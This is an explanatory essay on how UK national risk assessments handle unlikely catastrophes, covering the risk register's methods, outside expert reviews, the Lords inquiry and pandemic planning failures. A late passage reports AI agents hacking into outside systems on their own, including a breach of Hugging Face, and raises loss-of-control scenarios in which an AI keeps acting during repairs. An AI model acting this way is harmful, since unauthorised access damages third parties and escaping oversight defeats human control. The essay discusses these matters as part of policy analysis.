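# Outside experts and unlikely catastrophes in government foresight on technology

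## What government foresight is and why unlikely catastrophes strain it

Foresight is the organised study of possible futures. Governments use it to improve decisions they must take now, without expecting it to predict a single outcome. To decide what to stockpile this year, for example, a health ministry might work through several ways a new virus could spread. Part of the work is horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new risks or technologies. An official might follow the falling price of made-to-order DNA, for instance, because cheaper DNA could bring dangerous pathogens within more people's reach.

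Governments also rank the serious risks they already know about by likelihood and impact, in an internal document called a national risk assessment. The United Kingdom's is the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), whose 2019 edition covered about 130 risks, according to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). A national risk register is the published version, without the sensitive content. The current British one is the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026).

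"Pandemic" or "flood" is too vague to rank, so for each risk officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario that planners should prepare for. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) describes this as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The pandemic scenario assumes that half the population falls ill.

An extreme risk is a risk of very low or unknown probability whose impact would be catastrophic, such as a large meteor strike. The House of Lords committee, however, found no single accepted definition and chose one that mentions only impact. The choice matters because some specialists deny that these risks are unlikely. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, told the committee that extreme risks "are not low in their probability", and put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one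 in six. His estimate is one person's judgement about events that have mostly never happened, but calling such events improbable is also a judgement that has to be defended.

### Two documents and many owners

The government produces the NSRA and the register through the same process. The NSRA has two versions, classified Official-Sensitive and Secret. The Official-Sensitive version goes to local resilience forums, which are the partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that plan for emergencies in each area. Everyone else gets the register, which the government writes mainly for businesses, voluntary organisations and professional planners. The 2026 edition contains 95 risks: 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios.

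In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), Roger Hargreaves, then director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that ran the process, said that the "overwhelming majority" of the 130 risks appeared in both the public register and the confidential assessment. Oliver Dowden, in a foreword he wrote as deputy prime minister, gave national security and commercial confidentiality as examples of reasons for leaving information out. The UK government now calls its approach "transparent by default", but acknowledges that it leaves out some highly sensitive areas relating to conflict. Readers who have only the register cannot check how much is missing.

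Each risk in the NSRA belongs to a lead government department, whose minister is responsible for preparing for it. The environment department, for example, handles environmental risks. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register, the lead department also assesses how likely the risk is and how much damage it would do. Hargreaves's secretariat refereed the process, but the House of Lords noted that the secretariat had no power to formally audit a department's preparedness.

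The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), published in July, covers 26 medium- to long-term risks. These chronic risks, which include climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of artificial intelligence, weaken a country over years. The government uses a separate method to assess the acute risks in the register, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response, such as a fire or a terrorist attack.

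A risk ranking compares many risks so that ministers can decide where to direct money and attention, which requires an estimate of how likely each risk is. In a scenario exercise, participants take one event as given and work through what would follow, who would act, and where the plans would fail. They do not need to agree first on how probable the event is. The insurance market Lloyd's of London does something similar with its "Realistic Disaster Scenarios", which it uses to test whether individual syndicates and the whole market could withstand a chain of extreme losses.

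Single scenarios are hard to compare. The Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* (2012), a study by outside specialists, pointed out that a worst-case flood and a worst-case tornado will differ in both likelihood and damage, so a planner cannot tell which deserves more money by comparing them. Hargreaves defended ranking on related grounds. He told the House of Lords that before 2005, a meeting about risks could turn into people listing every horror they could imagine, and planning then followed their perceptions and prejudices. The British system combines the two approaches by choosing one scenario for each risk and ranking the risks. This works tolerably well as long as somebody can say how likely each scenario is.

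### A low probability and an unknown one

Most people would not think of a storm surge overtopping the Thames Barrier, London's movable flood defence, but as the Government Office for Science observed, many experts have a reasonable understanding of it. Flood specialists use past records to estimate a return period, the average interval between floods of a given size. A flood with a return period of 100 years has a 1% chance of happening in any one year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Climate change and new building can make the estimate less accurate, but specialists can debate it and use the records to correct it.

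If a technology is three years old and has never caused a disaster, its yearly chance of causing one could be one in a million or one in fifty. Even at one in fifty, three years would pass without a disaster about 94% of the time, so the clean record hardly helps to choose between the two estimates.

The difference matters for budgeting. Suppose, with invented figures, that either disaster would cost £10 billion. At 1% a year, the flood costs an average of £100 million a year, so a finance ministry could justify spending up to that much annually on a defence that would prevent it entirely. If the technology's yearly chance of causing disaster is anywhere between one in a million and one in a hundred, the average cost is between £10,000 and £100 million a year, which is too wide a range to settle how much to spend.

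Sam Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the Lords committee distinguished "high-uncertainty" risks from high-impact, low-probability risks, and argued that the NSRA captured neither well. Officials could record the difference in the 2019 edition, which described the uncertainty in each risk's assessment. But a planner who looks only at a low likelihood score cannot tell whether it is based on good measurements or a guess.

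There is also no clear line between the flood and the new technology, only a difference in how much experts know about them. Scientists have identified severe space weather, in which solar activity disrupts power and communications, as a danger, but they understand it poorly. Experts can also be wrong about hazards they have studied for decades. The Blackett Review cited the 2011 Japanese earthquake, whose magnitude specialists had not thought possible on that segment of the fault. A "known" probability is therefore only as reliable as the science behind it.

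### What makes technological catastrophe harder

Estimating the risk of catastrophe from a new technology is difficult partly because there is no record of past cases. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) notes that people tend to judge probability by how often something has happened before. That method fails for human extinction, because nobody would be left to count it. Lesser accidents can provide some evidence, which is why the Blackett panel wanted government to review near misses, but a new technology may not have produced many.

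Any estimate officials reach can go out of date quickly, because a new capability can change the likelihood of a risk already in the register while its scenario stays the same. The UK Government gives the example of cyber attacks. AI can automate the launching of an attack, which makes attacks faster and lowers the barrier to entry. River floods change too, but mostly along trends that scientists can measure. Hargreaves acknowledged the difficulty in general terms when he explained that the NSRA looked only a short way ahead because the direction a risk will take is more uncertain over longer periods.

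The people who understand a product best often work for the firm that makes it, and outsiders with good data can still go wrong. The Government Office for Science gives the example of low-tar cigarettes. In the 1960s public health scientists expected them to reduce harm, provided smokers did not compensate by smoking more. Surveys suggested that smokers who switched did not smoke more cigarettes, and policy followed the surveys. The scientists had not anticipated that manufacturers would redesign the cigarette with ventilation holes, which smokers could cover with their fingers while taking more frequent puffs. A tobacco company scientist who knew the design could have seen that the number of cigarettes smoked, though counted correctly, was the wrong measure. A government that assesses a technology in the hands of a few companies or laboratories risks the same mistake.

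Assigning ownership is also difficult, because the lead-department system suits risks that fall within one ministry's field, and a general-purpose technology does not. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a parliamentary question from February 2026 about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and he pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A sudden AI accident, however, would be an acute event whose cause is covered in the chronic assessment, and its effects might be the responsibility of the departments for water, power or health. To address this, the government requires every risk owner to show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to acute ones.

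The people who watch technology are not always well connected to the people who rank risks. The government set up an Office for Science and Technology Strategy in 2021, with horizon scanning of emerging technology among its tasks, but the House of Lords reported that there were no plans for this work to inform the NSRA. In 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in national governments, international bodies, civil society and business, and found widespread scepticism that existing governance could cope with a global catastrophe. One interviewee who wrote AI policy was "not sure" what the response to a sudden international crisis involving AI would be. The interviewees were found through contacts and referrals and are too few to represent policymakers in general, and the interviews predate most of the institutions that now deal with AI.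 Still, they suggest that some people working on policy shared the concerns of outside critics.

### The Blackett review

A decade earlier, British officials had consulted outside experts (specialists not employed by the government making the assessment) about unlikely risks. Blackett reviews are short studies in which a small panel from universities and industry answers a technical question for government. In autumn 2010 Sir John Beddington, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, convened one for the Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office on how to "minimise strategic surprises" from high-impact, low-probability risks. The panel met three times over nine months, and the Government Office for Science published the results on 13 January 2012.

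David Spiegelhalter, a statistician on the panel, agreed at a meeting in November 2010 that such risks lay at the limits of science and that the problem was putting numbers on them, according to a summary by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2010).

The review made eleven recommendations, seven for all departments and four for the Cabinet Office. The first was to make greater use of external experts in risk assumptions, judgements and analyses. Under others, the Cabinet Office would strengthen expert scrutiny of the national assessment and have departments keep databases of suitable specialists. The review also advised better systems for detecting early signs of risks, more use of probabilistic analysis where it was available, and attention to hazards that compound one another. The executive summary highlighted two recurring themes, the need to include external experts and a "readiness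 to consider unlikely risks".

The case for using outside experts to assess unlikely catastrophes is roughly that rare events leave little data, so assessing them relies on judgement, and the result depends heavily on whose judgement it is. A closed group tends to dismiss what its own profession finds improbable. The panel therefore recommended drawing on a very wide range of disciplines and encouraging members to speak candidly. It also described red teaming, in which a group looks for weaknesses in a system or plan.

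The review argued for using outside experts but was frank about their failings. It said that experts avoid scenarios outside their "comfort zones". Academic scientists in particular dread being wrong in public and may withhold an opinion until more evidence arrives, which is little help to an official who must decide whether to evacuate a city. An annex proposed seeking opinions on very rare events from people in whom this aversion is less acute, but did not explain how to identify them. A panel picked for its willingness to contemplate disaster might also exaggerate the risks.

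The Government Office for Science wrote the text from the panel's discussions and material that members supplied. The text offers informed opinion about how to assess risk, not a test of whether outsiders make assessments more accurate. Its recommendations did not bind ministers, since the government still had to examine each one. Beddington later told a UK parliamentary committee that the review had come up with an alternative to the risk matrix he had inherited, a grid of likelihood against impact, but the 2026 register still uses a matrix.

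Outside experts continued to warn government about unlikely catastrophes. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) urged policymakers to take account of low-probability risks that could end in human extinction. Their chapter appeared in the Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report, with a notice that the contributors' views were not government policy. In 2020, Hargreaves still described the "biggest question" for his team as how to draw on as much external expertise as possible without being swamped by it.

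### From choosing a risk to publishing it

In the British system, as the House of Lords described it in 2021, a department scans its own field for risks. When it identifies one, such as a river flood, it writes a reasonable worst-case scenario in consultation with experts, its chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence community and industry. In the 2026 edition, the river flood lasts two weeks in a large urban area and knocks out services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. A new technology can drop out at this early stage if no department is looking for it, or if nobody consulted can say what a plausible disaster would be.

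Expert groups then challenge the scenario. Internal NSRA guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists ten, including a cyber group, a behavioural science group, an international group of academics and the Natural Hazards Partnership, which is the obvious group to review the flood. Once the scenario is agreed, the department that owns the risk fills in a template with the scenario's likelihood and impact. The long record of past floods matters most at this step.

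The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, the deputy national security advisers and committees of officials and ministers review the completed assessments before sign-off. The approved assessments form the NSRA. The Cabinet Office prepares the public register from it, and the local forums draw up registers for their own areas, where the national risk of flooding may appear as the risk that a particular river will flood.

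## How national risk assessments filter out unlikely risks

The river flood passes easily through each of those stages, but a catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand annual chance may not. Officials can leave it out at several points without ever deciding that it does not matter.

### Getting onto the list

The UK Government describes every risk in the register as a realistic possibility that would have a national impact. Whether a risk counts as realistic depends on whom officials ask and how those people interpret the question.

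Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, argue that national risk assessments omit almost all of the largest risks. In a summary of their work, they give the example of eruptions on the scale of Mount Tambora's in 1815, which could devastate agriculture around the world. The chance of one happening somewhere is about 1 in 625 a year, or 0.8% over five years, which is high enough to score 2 out of 5 for likelihood on the current British scale. Yet neither the British nor the Swiss assessment mentioned such an eruption, although both gave probabilities for other eruptions. Apparently nobody proposed a distant eruption as a national risk.

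### A short horizon

In the 2019 assessment, officials estimated the likelihood of every risk over two years. Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the House of Lords committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee agreed that such a short period led officials to underrate unlikely and slow-moving risks. It also worried about risks that change quickly. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, had told it that officials should assess a risk's "velocity", meaning how fast it can go from unlikely to likely.

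Officials now look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, but still look two years ahead for malicious acts such as cyber attacks because they judge that these threats change much faster. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, published with the 2023 register, defines likelihood as the chance that a scenario happens at least once in the assessment period. The table gives the five likelihood scores in the 2026 register and the yearly chance each implies if that chance stays constant.

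| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance, accident or natural hazard (5 years) | Yearly chance, malicious act (2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 25% | above 5.6% | above 13.4% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 1 | below 0.2% | below 0.04% | below 0.1% |

Because the two periods differ in length, risks with the same annual probability can get different scores. If a laboratory leak and a deliberate release of the same pathogen each have a 0.3% chance of happening in a year, the leak scores 3 and the release scores 2, only because the release is assessed over a shorter period. Vallance had already warned the Lords that officials calculated likelihood differently for malicious and other risks, and that this could skew planning and funding.

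### One scenario for each risk

The matrix has a score for any likelihood below 0.2%, so a low likelihood does not by itself exclude a risk. The choice of scenario is more restrictive, because officials assess a reasonable worst case, which rules out highly unlikely extremes before scoring begins. If they assess a pandemic that makes half the population ill, they will not separately assess a less likely one that kills far more of the people it infects. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses a similar method, in which officials discount "extreme or implausible variations". But an extreme variation can be plausible, so a rule that treats the two words as interchangeable will exclude some disasters that could well happen.

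The 2017 register shows how much can depend on this choice. Officials estimated that pandemic influenza could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in the UK, and that emerging infectious diseases, a category that included new coronaviruses, could kill up to 100. By 18 November 2021, 166,730 people had died with COVID-19 on their death certificates, which was within the range officials had given for influenza. Hargreaves told the Lords that there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would mean influenza. The government has since replaced the influenza scenario with one for an unknown pathogen, which covers all five routes of transmission.

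Three chief scientific advisers (Vallance, Beddington and Mark Walport) suggested to the Lords that officials should consider several scenarios for a risk. A planner who considers only one cannot see what Beddington called the "enormous variation" between the most probable case, the reasonable worst case and the very worst.

### Scoring likelihood and impact

Each likelihood band except the lowest and highest covers a fivefold range. The highest band has no subdivisions because the government considers everything in the register fairly unlikely, according to The Record's report on the 2023 edition. The lowest band has no lower limit, so an accident with a yearly chance of one in 3,000 gets the same score as one with a chance of one in a billion.

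The House of Lords noted that estimates of likelihood can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, which is enough to move a risk by at least one band. Boyd and Wilson cite the researcher Kevin Kohler's finding that the Swiss assessment put the annual chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015, but at 1 in 1,700 in 2020, after a new mathematical analysis. On the British five-year scale, the same storm would have dropped from a score of 4 to a score of 2. Later evidence from tree rings suggests that the higher probability may have been closer.

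Officials score a scenario's impact from 1 to 5 on human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. They used to average these scores, and Beddington told the Lords that the result was not meaningful. An event that scored 5 for human welfare and 1 for the other six would average about 1.6. The UK Government now says the most severe consequences drive the overall score, which removes that problem.

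The impact scale still cannot distinguish between the most extreme risks. The highest score is 5, "catastrophic", so a disaster that killed a hundred thousand people and one that killed most of the population would both score 5. Kohler found that, of the nine countries he studied, only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top categories that roughly matched the impact of COVID-19. Even their scales could not distinguish COVID-19 from a worse disaster.

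### A rare catastrophe and a common flood

In an invented example, an accidental catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would kill one million people, while a flood has a 10% chance and would kill 50. Multiplying chance by deaths gives an average of 1,000 deaths a year for the catastrophe and 5 for the flood.

Over five years, the catastrophe has about a 0.5% chance of happening, so it scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The flood has a 41% chance and scores 5 for likelihood. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 register classes up to 200 deaths as "moderate", which is a 3, so the flood scores at most 3 for impact if judged by deaths alone. Multiplying the two scores, a common shortcut with such grids, would give 10 for the catastrophe and 15 for the flood. The flood would rank higher, although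 its average toll is 200 times smaller.

Under the old two-year horizon, the catastrophe's chance would have been just under 0.2%, in the lowest band. Over 20 years its chance is about 2%, which scores 3. The flood's score cannot rise above 5, so a longer horizon brings the two closer together on the matrix.

Nobody can measure a yearly chance of 0.1% for something that has never happened, but the comparison holds even if that estimate is far too high. The catastrophe would still match the flood's average toll if its real chance were one in 200,000 a year.

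Expected deaths are also only one way to set priorities. A minister might reasonably spend more on the flood because engineers know how to stop it. The UK government's older *Factsheet 2 National Security Risk Assessment* says that a higher priority does not automatically bring more money, because some capabilities cost more than others and some already have enough funding. Vallance told the Lords that decision makers should not judge how much attention a risk deserves from the matrix alone. A planner who follows his advice still needs to know about the 200-fold difference, which the matrix does not show.

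### How assumptions reorder a ranking

Boyd and Wilson tested how much a ranking depends on choices that readers of a risk register rarely see. They made up six risks, labelled A to F, with different probabilities and consequences, and ranked them by expected deaths. Then they varied four assumptions:

- the scenario, which was either a challenging case or the worst case
- the time horizon, which was either one year or 50 years
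- the discount rate, which reduces the value of future harm and was either 0% or 3% a year
- the decision rule, which turns the estimates into an order of priority

The order of priority changed in seven of the eight analyses. A 50-year horizon, for example, favours a growing risk over a steady one, because most of the growing risk's harm comes late. A discount rate of 3% reduces that advantage, since a death 50 years from now then counts for about 0.23 of a death today. Both choices are defensible and reflect different views of how much the future matters. Boyd and Wilson argue that governments should debate such choices openly before they rank risks.

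They also plotted the six risks on a matrix. Risks B, D and F landed close together in the top-priority corner, although D's expected deaths were 20 times B's. Because they designed the risks to illustrate the problem, the exercise shows that rankings can change and that a matrix can hide large differences, but not how often either happens in a real assessment.

Boyd and Wilson also examined five national risk assessments and found few, if any, global catastrophic or existential risks in them. They report that the nine assessments Kohler studied showed the same pattern. Norway's came closest, with one sentence saying that a large volcanic eruption could cool the earth by several degrees, but it did not discuss the global consequences.

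The two authors then made simple estimates for several existential risks. They looked only one year ahead and counted only people alive today, so that nobody could attribute the result to concern for distant generations. Several of the risks still had more expected deaths than any risk that national assessments commonly include. The result depends on the probabilities they used, which they acknowledge are highly uncertain. But they reached it without a long horizon, so extending the horizon of national assessments would not be enough if nobody puts these risks on the list.

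### What reviewers asked for and what changed

The House of Lords committee concluded in 2021 that the matrix "may be misleading and lead to a false sense of confidence". It wanted a five-year horizon with yearly updates, plus a 15-year assessment of unlikely risks, chronic risks and the most significant ones. It proposed a second matrix comparing impact with the country's vulnerability, which would help when nobody can estimate a risk's likelihood. It also asked for several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms, and a short list of risks with very high consequences.

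In January 2021 the secretariat behind the NSRA commissioned outside engineers to review the 2019 method. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* sets out what they learned from interviews and 17 case studies in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. Engineers in those industries must plan for a plant explosion before one happens, so they study near misses and ask what could go wrong. The Academy advised organisations to base decisions on impact and preparedness, "with less focus on likelihood", and to consider a range of scenarios. It also said they should decide how often to review a risk based on how sensitive it is to technological and social change.

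The Royal Academy of Engineering made 13 recommendations to the government, and says that officials adopted many of them for the 2021/22 assessment. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023) also says that the review, led by Sheffield professor Joan Cordiner, contributed to changes in the 2023 assessment and register. Both institutions have an interest in saying so, but several later changes match what the reviewers wanted. Officials now use the longer horizon for non-malicious risks, and independently chaired expert panels review the assessments, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

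Other proposals had less effect. The government's 2026 account of its method still describes one scenario for each risk and one matrix of likelihood against impact, with no 15-year assessment. The Lords also wanted a shorter register, but it grew from 38 risks in the 2020 edition to 95 in the 2026 edition.

### The 2026 register and artificial intelligence

The UK Government published the current register on 14 July 2026 with seven new risks. Its guide names them as:

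- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a "digital resilience failure" like the global IT outage of July 2024
- interference in democracy
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

The Cabinet Office press release *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* also gives a total of seven risks but includes a cyber attack on police systems, which the guide does not mention.

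Nearly all of these have happened somewhere or closely resemble something that has. For example, the government says it added the water attack because of reported attacks on the water sector. Infosecurity Magazine reports that officials gave the three cyber attacks a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact. They were much less sure about the digital failure, giving it a likelihood anywhere from 1% to above 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Those ranges cover nine of the 25 squares in the guide's matrix, but the guide places the risk in one.

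AI first appeared in the register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the document "barely mentioned" it and called for a sub-committee of the National Security Council to follow the risk. Jones later became Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister and presented the 2026 edition to Parliament. In that edition, AI appears mainly as something that makes other risks worse. The Cabinet Office, for instance, linked the new cyber entries to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI.

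The seven additions do not include loss of control over an AI system. Jarvis said in a parliamentary answer, recorded by Parallel Parliament, that the science department's AI risk register already contained such scenarios. His answer and the list of additions together suggest that loss of control has no entry of its own in the national register. A planner reading an existing entry, such as the one for power failure, might not learn that an AI system could cause the failure and keep acting while engineers tried to repair it.

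On 12 October 2026 the government announced that it would prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* notes that the announcement followed several incidents in which AI agents had hacked into outside systems on their own, including a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but officials can no longer dismiss this kind of risk on the grounds that it has never happened. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

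### Budgets, speculation and common consequences

Some filter is necessary because anyone could fill a register with invented risks, and ranking by expected loss would not keep them out. An invented event with a supposed one-in-a-billion chance each year of killing all eight billion people on Earth would have an average toll of eight deaths a year, more than the flood's five. No evidence could show whether the real chance was one in a billion or one in a trillion.

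Even a list of familiar risks can become too long to use. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, told the House of Lords that the 38 risks in the 2020 register were not much help in deciding where to spend money. David Blagden, an academic, suggested that such lists keep growing because officials do not want events to prove them wrong.

This is a good argument for demanding evidence, such as a known mechanism or a near miss, before a risk goes on the list, but a weaker one for excluding risks because they are unlikely. There can be real evidence for an unlikely risk. Geologists, for example, can study the remains of past eruptions on the scale of Tambora.

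The UK Government also defends its method by arguing that it does not need to foresee every cause. It says that it prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services, and maintains stockpiles and expert response teams for any emergency. A hospital that loses electricity, for example, needs a generator whether a storm or a hacker cut the supply. Such preparation may be the best available protection against risks that nobody has thought of, and several of the method's critics wanted more of it. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, for instance, proposed that officials start with the impacts and work backwards.

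Officials still have to decide how large an emergency to prepare for. They base their planning assumptions on the largest plausible consequences of the risks in the NSRA, so a scenario they have excluded cannot affect how much they stockpile. Food reserves meant for a two-week flood, for example, would not last through a worldwide harvest failure.

There is also some doubt about whether the general plans would work. The National Audit Office's *The UK’s resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that central government did not fully know whether different sectors would respond to a solar storm with general plans or specific ones, and that exercises to test the plans had been limited. The audit covered only one risk, but that risk has been in the register for years.

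A longer horizon would give officials a reason to consider events that are unlikely in the next five years but fairly likely within a generation. But Hargreaves's point about growing uncertainty fully applies to a technology that changes every few months, for which a 15-year probability may be little more than a guess. The Lords committee also heard calls for a continually updated assessment. Gideon Henderson, chief scientific adviser at the environment department, supported continuous review but warned that without a regular deadline, nothing forces officials to act.

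The alternative is to assess extreme risks separately. According to Boyd and Wilson, the European Commission recommends that national assessments include any risk whose likely impact exceeds 0.6% of gross national income, however rare the risk, and ideally look at least 25 to 35 years ahead. In the United States, a law passed in 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, and RAND (2024) produced one at their request. A threshold based on impact keeps the list short without counting a risk's rarity against it, provided that officials also require evidence.

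The UK already accepts part of this reasoning, since it assesses chronic risks separately. A sudden catastrophe that is unlikely within five years fits neither process well. But listing a risk separately can also mean that no one prepares for it. Hargreaves called the NSRA the starting point for all of the government's preparedness work, so the people who write emergency plans may never see a risk assessed elsewhere. For example, the AI risk register includes loss of control, but a local forum or power company that plans from the national register will not find that scenario in it.

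## The case against closed official assessments, and the case for them

In a closed assessment, only officials and the people they select can see the evidence, reasoning or conclusions. Critics say this secrecy keeps warnings from people who need them and stops officials from finding out that they are wrong. For example, a power company that never sees the loss-of-control scenario cannot prepare for it, and its engineers cannot tell the officials who wrote the scenario that power grids do not fail that way.

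### How closure leads to mistakes

Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessment contains a serious error and each qualified reader has a one-in-five chance of noticing it. If five people read it independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one notices. With fifteen readers, the chance is 96%. But people who share training and assumptions do not read independently. If the error is a premise that all fifteen take for granted, the chance may be close to zero.

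The Natural Hazards Partnership, a consortium of British public bodies, checks parts of the NSRA. Ian Lisk, who chaired it, told the House of Lords committee that some of its agencies lacked the security clearance for the more classified material, which made a full review of the process difficult.

Officials can also all overlook the same risk. Beddington, who was chief scientific adviser when the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in April 2010, said that "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland", although eruptions there are frequent. Neither the 2008 register nor the one published a month before the eruption mentioned volcanoes. The ash closed 300 airports in 12 countries and cost airlines $1.7 billion. Both registers were public, so secrecy cannot fully explain the gap. Volcanologists could have pointed it out, but a missing risk may be harder to notice than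 a wrong number.

Outsiders cannot repeat an unpublished calculation. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the committee, gave an example in a House of Lords debate in January 2023. The government had once treated a solar storm like the Carrington Event of 1859, the largest since modern records began, as a one-in-100-year risk. He said the government changed the figure to one in 200 because more than a century had passed without another. That reason alone would be weak. The chance of 150 years without such a storm is 22% if the yearly risk is one in 100 and 47% if it is one in 200, so the quiet period only modestly favours the lower risk. Officials may have had better evidence, but a reader who saw only the new figure could not tell.

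Plans may also never reach the people who have to carry them out. Fiona Twycross, one of the local planners who gave evidence to the committee, said the government often asked local resilience forums to plan without giving them information it already had. Leigh Pomlett, speaking for the supply chain industry, said he did not know about the government's risk register. Anyone could download the register, so the problem in his case was poor communication.

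### Planning for influenza

By 2020, the British government had ranked pandemic influenza among its highest-priority risks for a decade. In the 2017 risk register, officials gave influenza and emerging infectious diseases the same likelihood score, four out of five. But they expected an emerging disease to make only several thousand people ill and kill up to 100, a tiny fraction of their worst case for influenza.

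The estimate for emerging diseases may have looked reasonable because SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003, killed about 800 people worldwide and nobody in the UK. But SARS was only one case, and a planner who used it as a guide to the worst case was assuming that the next coronavirus would be no harder to contain.

In 2016, officials had already rehearsed a worse case in Exercise Alice, which simulated a large British outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. They concluded that they needed, among other things, clarity about quarantine and self-isolation, instructions on using protective equipment, and a plan for taking samples in the community, all of which would matter in 2020. Yet the register published the next year still put the worst case at 100 deaths.

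In the same year, ministers, officials, hospitals and local planners took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not enough to cope. Karen Reddin, a disaster management lecturer who took part, told the House of Lords that there was a "lack of will" to act on the lessons because the EU referendum and Brexit competed for attention. The public could not read either exercise report until after the pandemic had begun, so outside specialists could not ask ministers what had become of the recommendations. But officials had the reports and still did not act on some of the main lessons.

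The assumption that the next pandemic would be influenza was hard to change. Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, described "monomaniacal attention on pandemic flu". Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, said that senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still infect tens of millions of people and kill millions. Outsiders also overrated Britain's preparedness. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' ability to deal with outbreaks, ranked the UK second in the world.

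When COVID-19 arrived, Britain had too little laboratory capacity and stopped community testing in March 2020. After the first wave it had the highest cumulative excess mortality in Europe. By the end of 2023, more than 235,000 people had died with the disease (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*), over 2,000 times the 2017 estimate.

### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

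In 2021 the UK government set up a public inquiry with legal powers to demand documents and sworn testimony, and appointed the retired judge Heather Hallett to chair it. For its first report, on preparedness, the inquiry obtained more than 200 witness statements and heard from 68 witnesses. In *Module 1*, Hallett (2024) concluded that the UK had been "ill prepared for dealing with a catastrophic emergency", even though people in the UK and abroad had thought it was one of the best-prepared countries.

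She blamed groupthink, in which members of a group come to think about the same things in the same way. She called it "a systemic flaw" that affected "officials, experts and ministers alike", according to Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response*. Either nobody had thought of what planners missed, or nobody could persuade enough colleagues to act on it. She held the leaders of the responsible organisations mainly at fault.

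Much of the criticism concerned the influenza strategy that the government adopted in 2011. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chair’s Statement*, the government never properly tested the strategy and abandoned it when the pandemic came. The Irish Times' *British public let down by flawed planning for Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2024) quotes Hallett as saying that successive health secretaries, the experts and officials who advised them, and the devolved governments that adopted the strategy were all responsible for failing to examine its flaws.

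These findings only partly support the case against closed assessments. The exercise reports were secret, and a small circle of advisers reinforced one another's assumptions. But the 2011 strategy and the register, with its estimate of 100 deaths, were both public, so anyone could have challenged them. Officials had also already brought in experts, many of whom shared the mistaken view. Consulting more people would have helped only if some of them disagreed and had enough standing to make others listen.

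The right warning is also easier to identify after a disaster than before it. Hallett claimed only that "some" of the human and financial cost might have been avoidable. Still, officials wrote the Alice and Cygnus lessons four years before the pandemic, so hindsight does not explain all of the criticism.

### The Lords inquiry into secrecy

The committee that Arbuthnot chaired had already examined the whole system of risk assessment. The House of Lords appointed it in October 2020, and it heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions and received 99 written submissions. In June 2021, as the hearings were ending, the government let members read the Official-Sensitive version of the NSRA.

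They concluded that the document's secrecy was unwarranted and that much of it should be public. More generally, they found that the government "defaults to secrecy too readily", and suggested that it sometimes did so for fear of criticism. They also described outside challenge as ad hoc. The government did not make it easy to find out who sat on the expert groups that reviewed the assessment.

The committee did not discuss what it had read because the assessment was classified, so the public had to take its word that the secrecy was unnecessary, just as it has to take officials' word that secrecy is needed. The members were independent of the people who wrote the assessment, but they mention seeing only the Official-Sensitive version, so their judgement may not apply to the Secret one.

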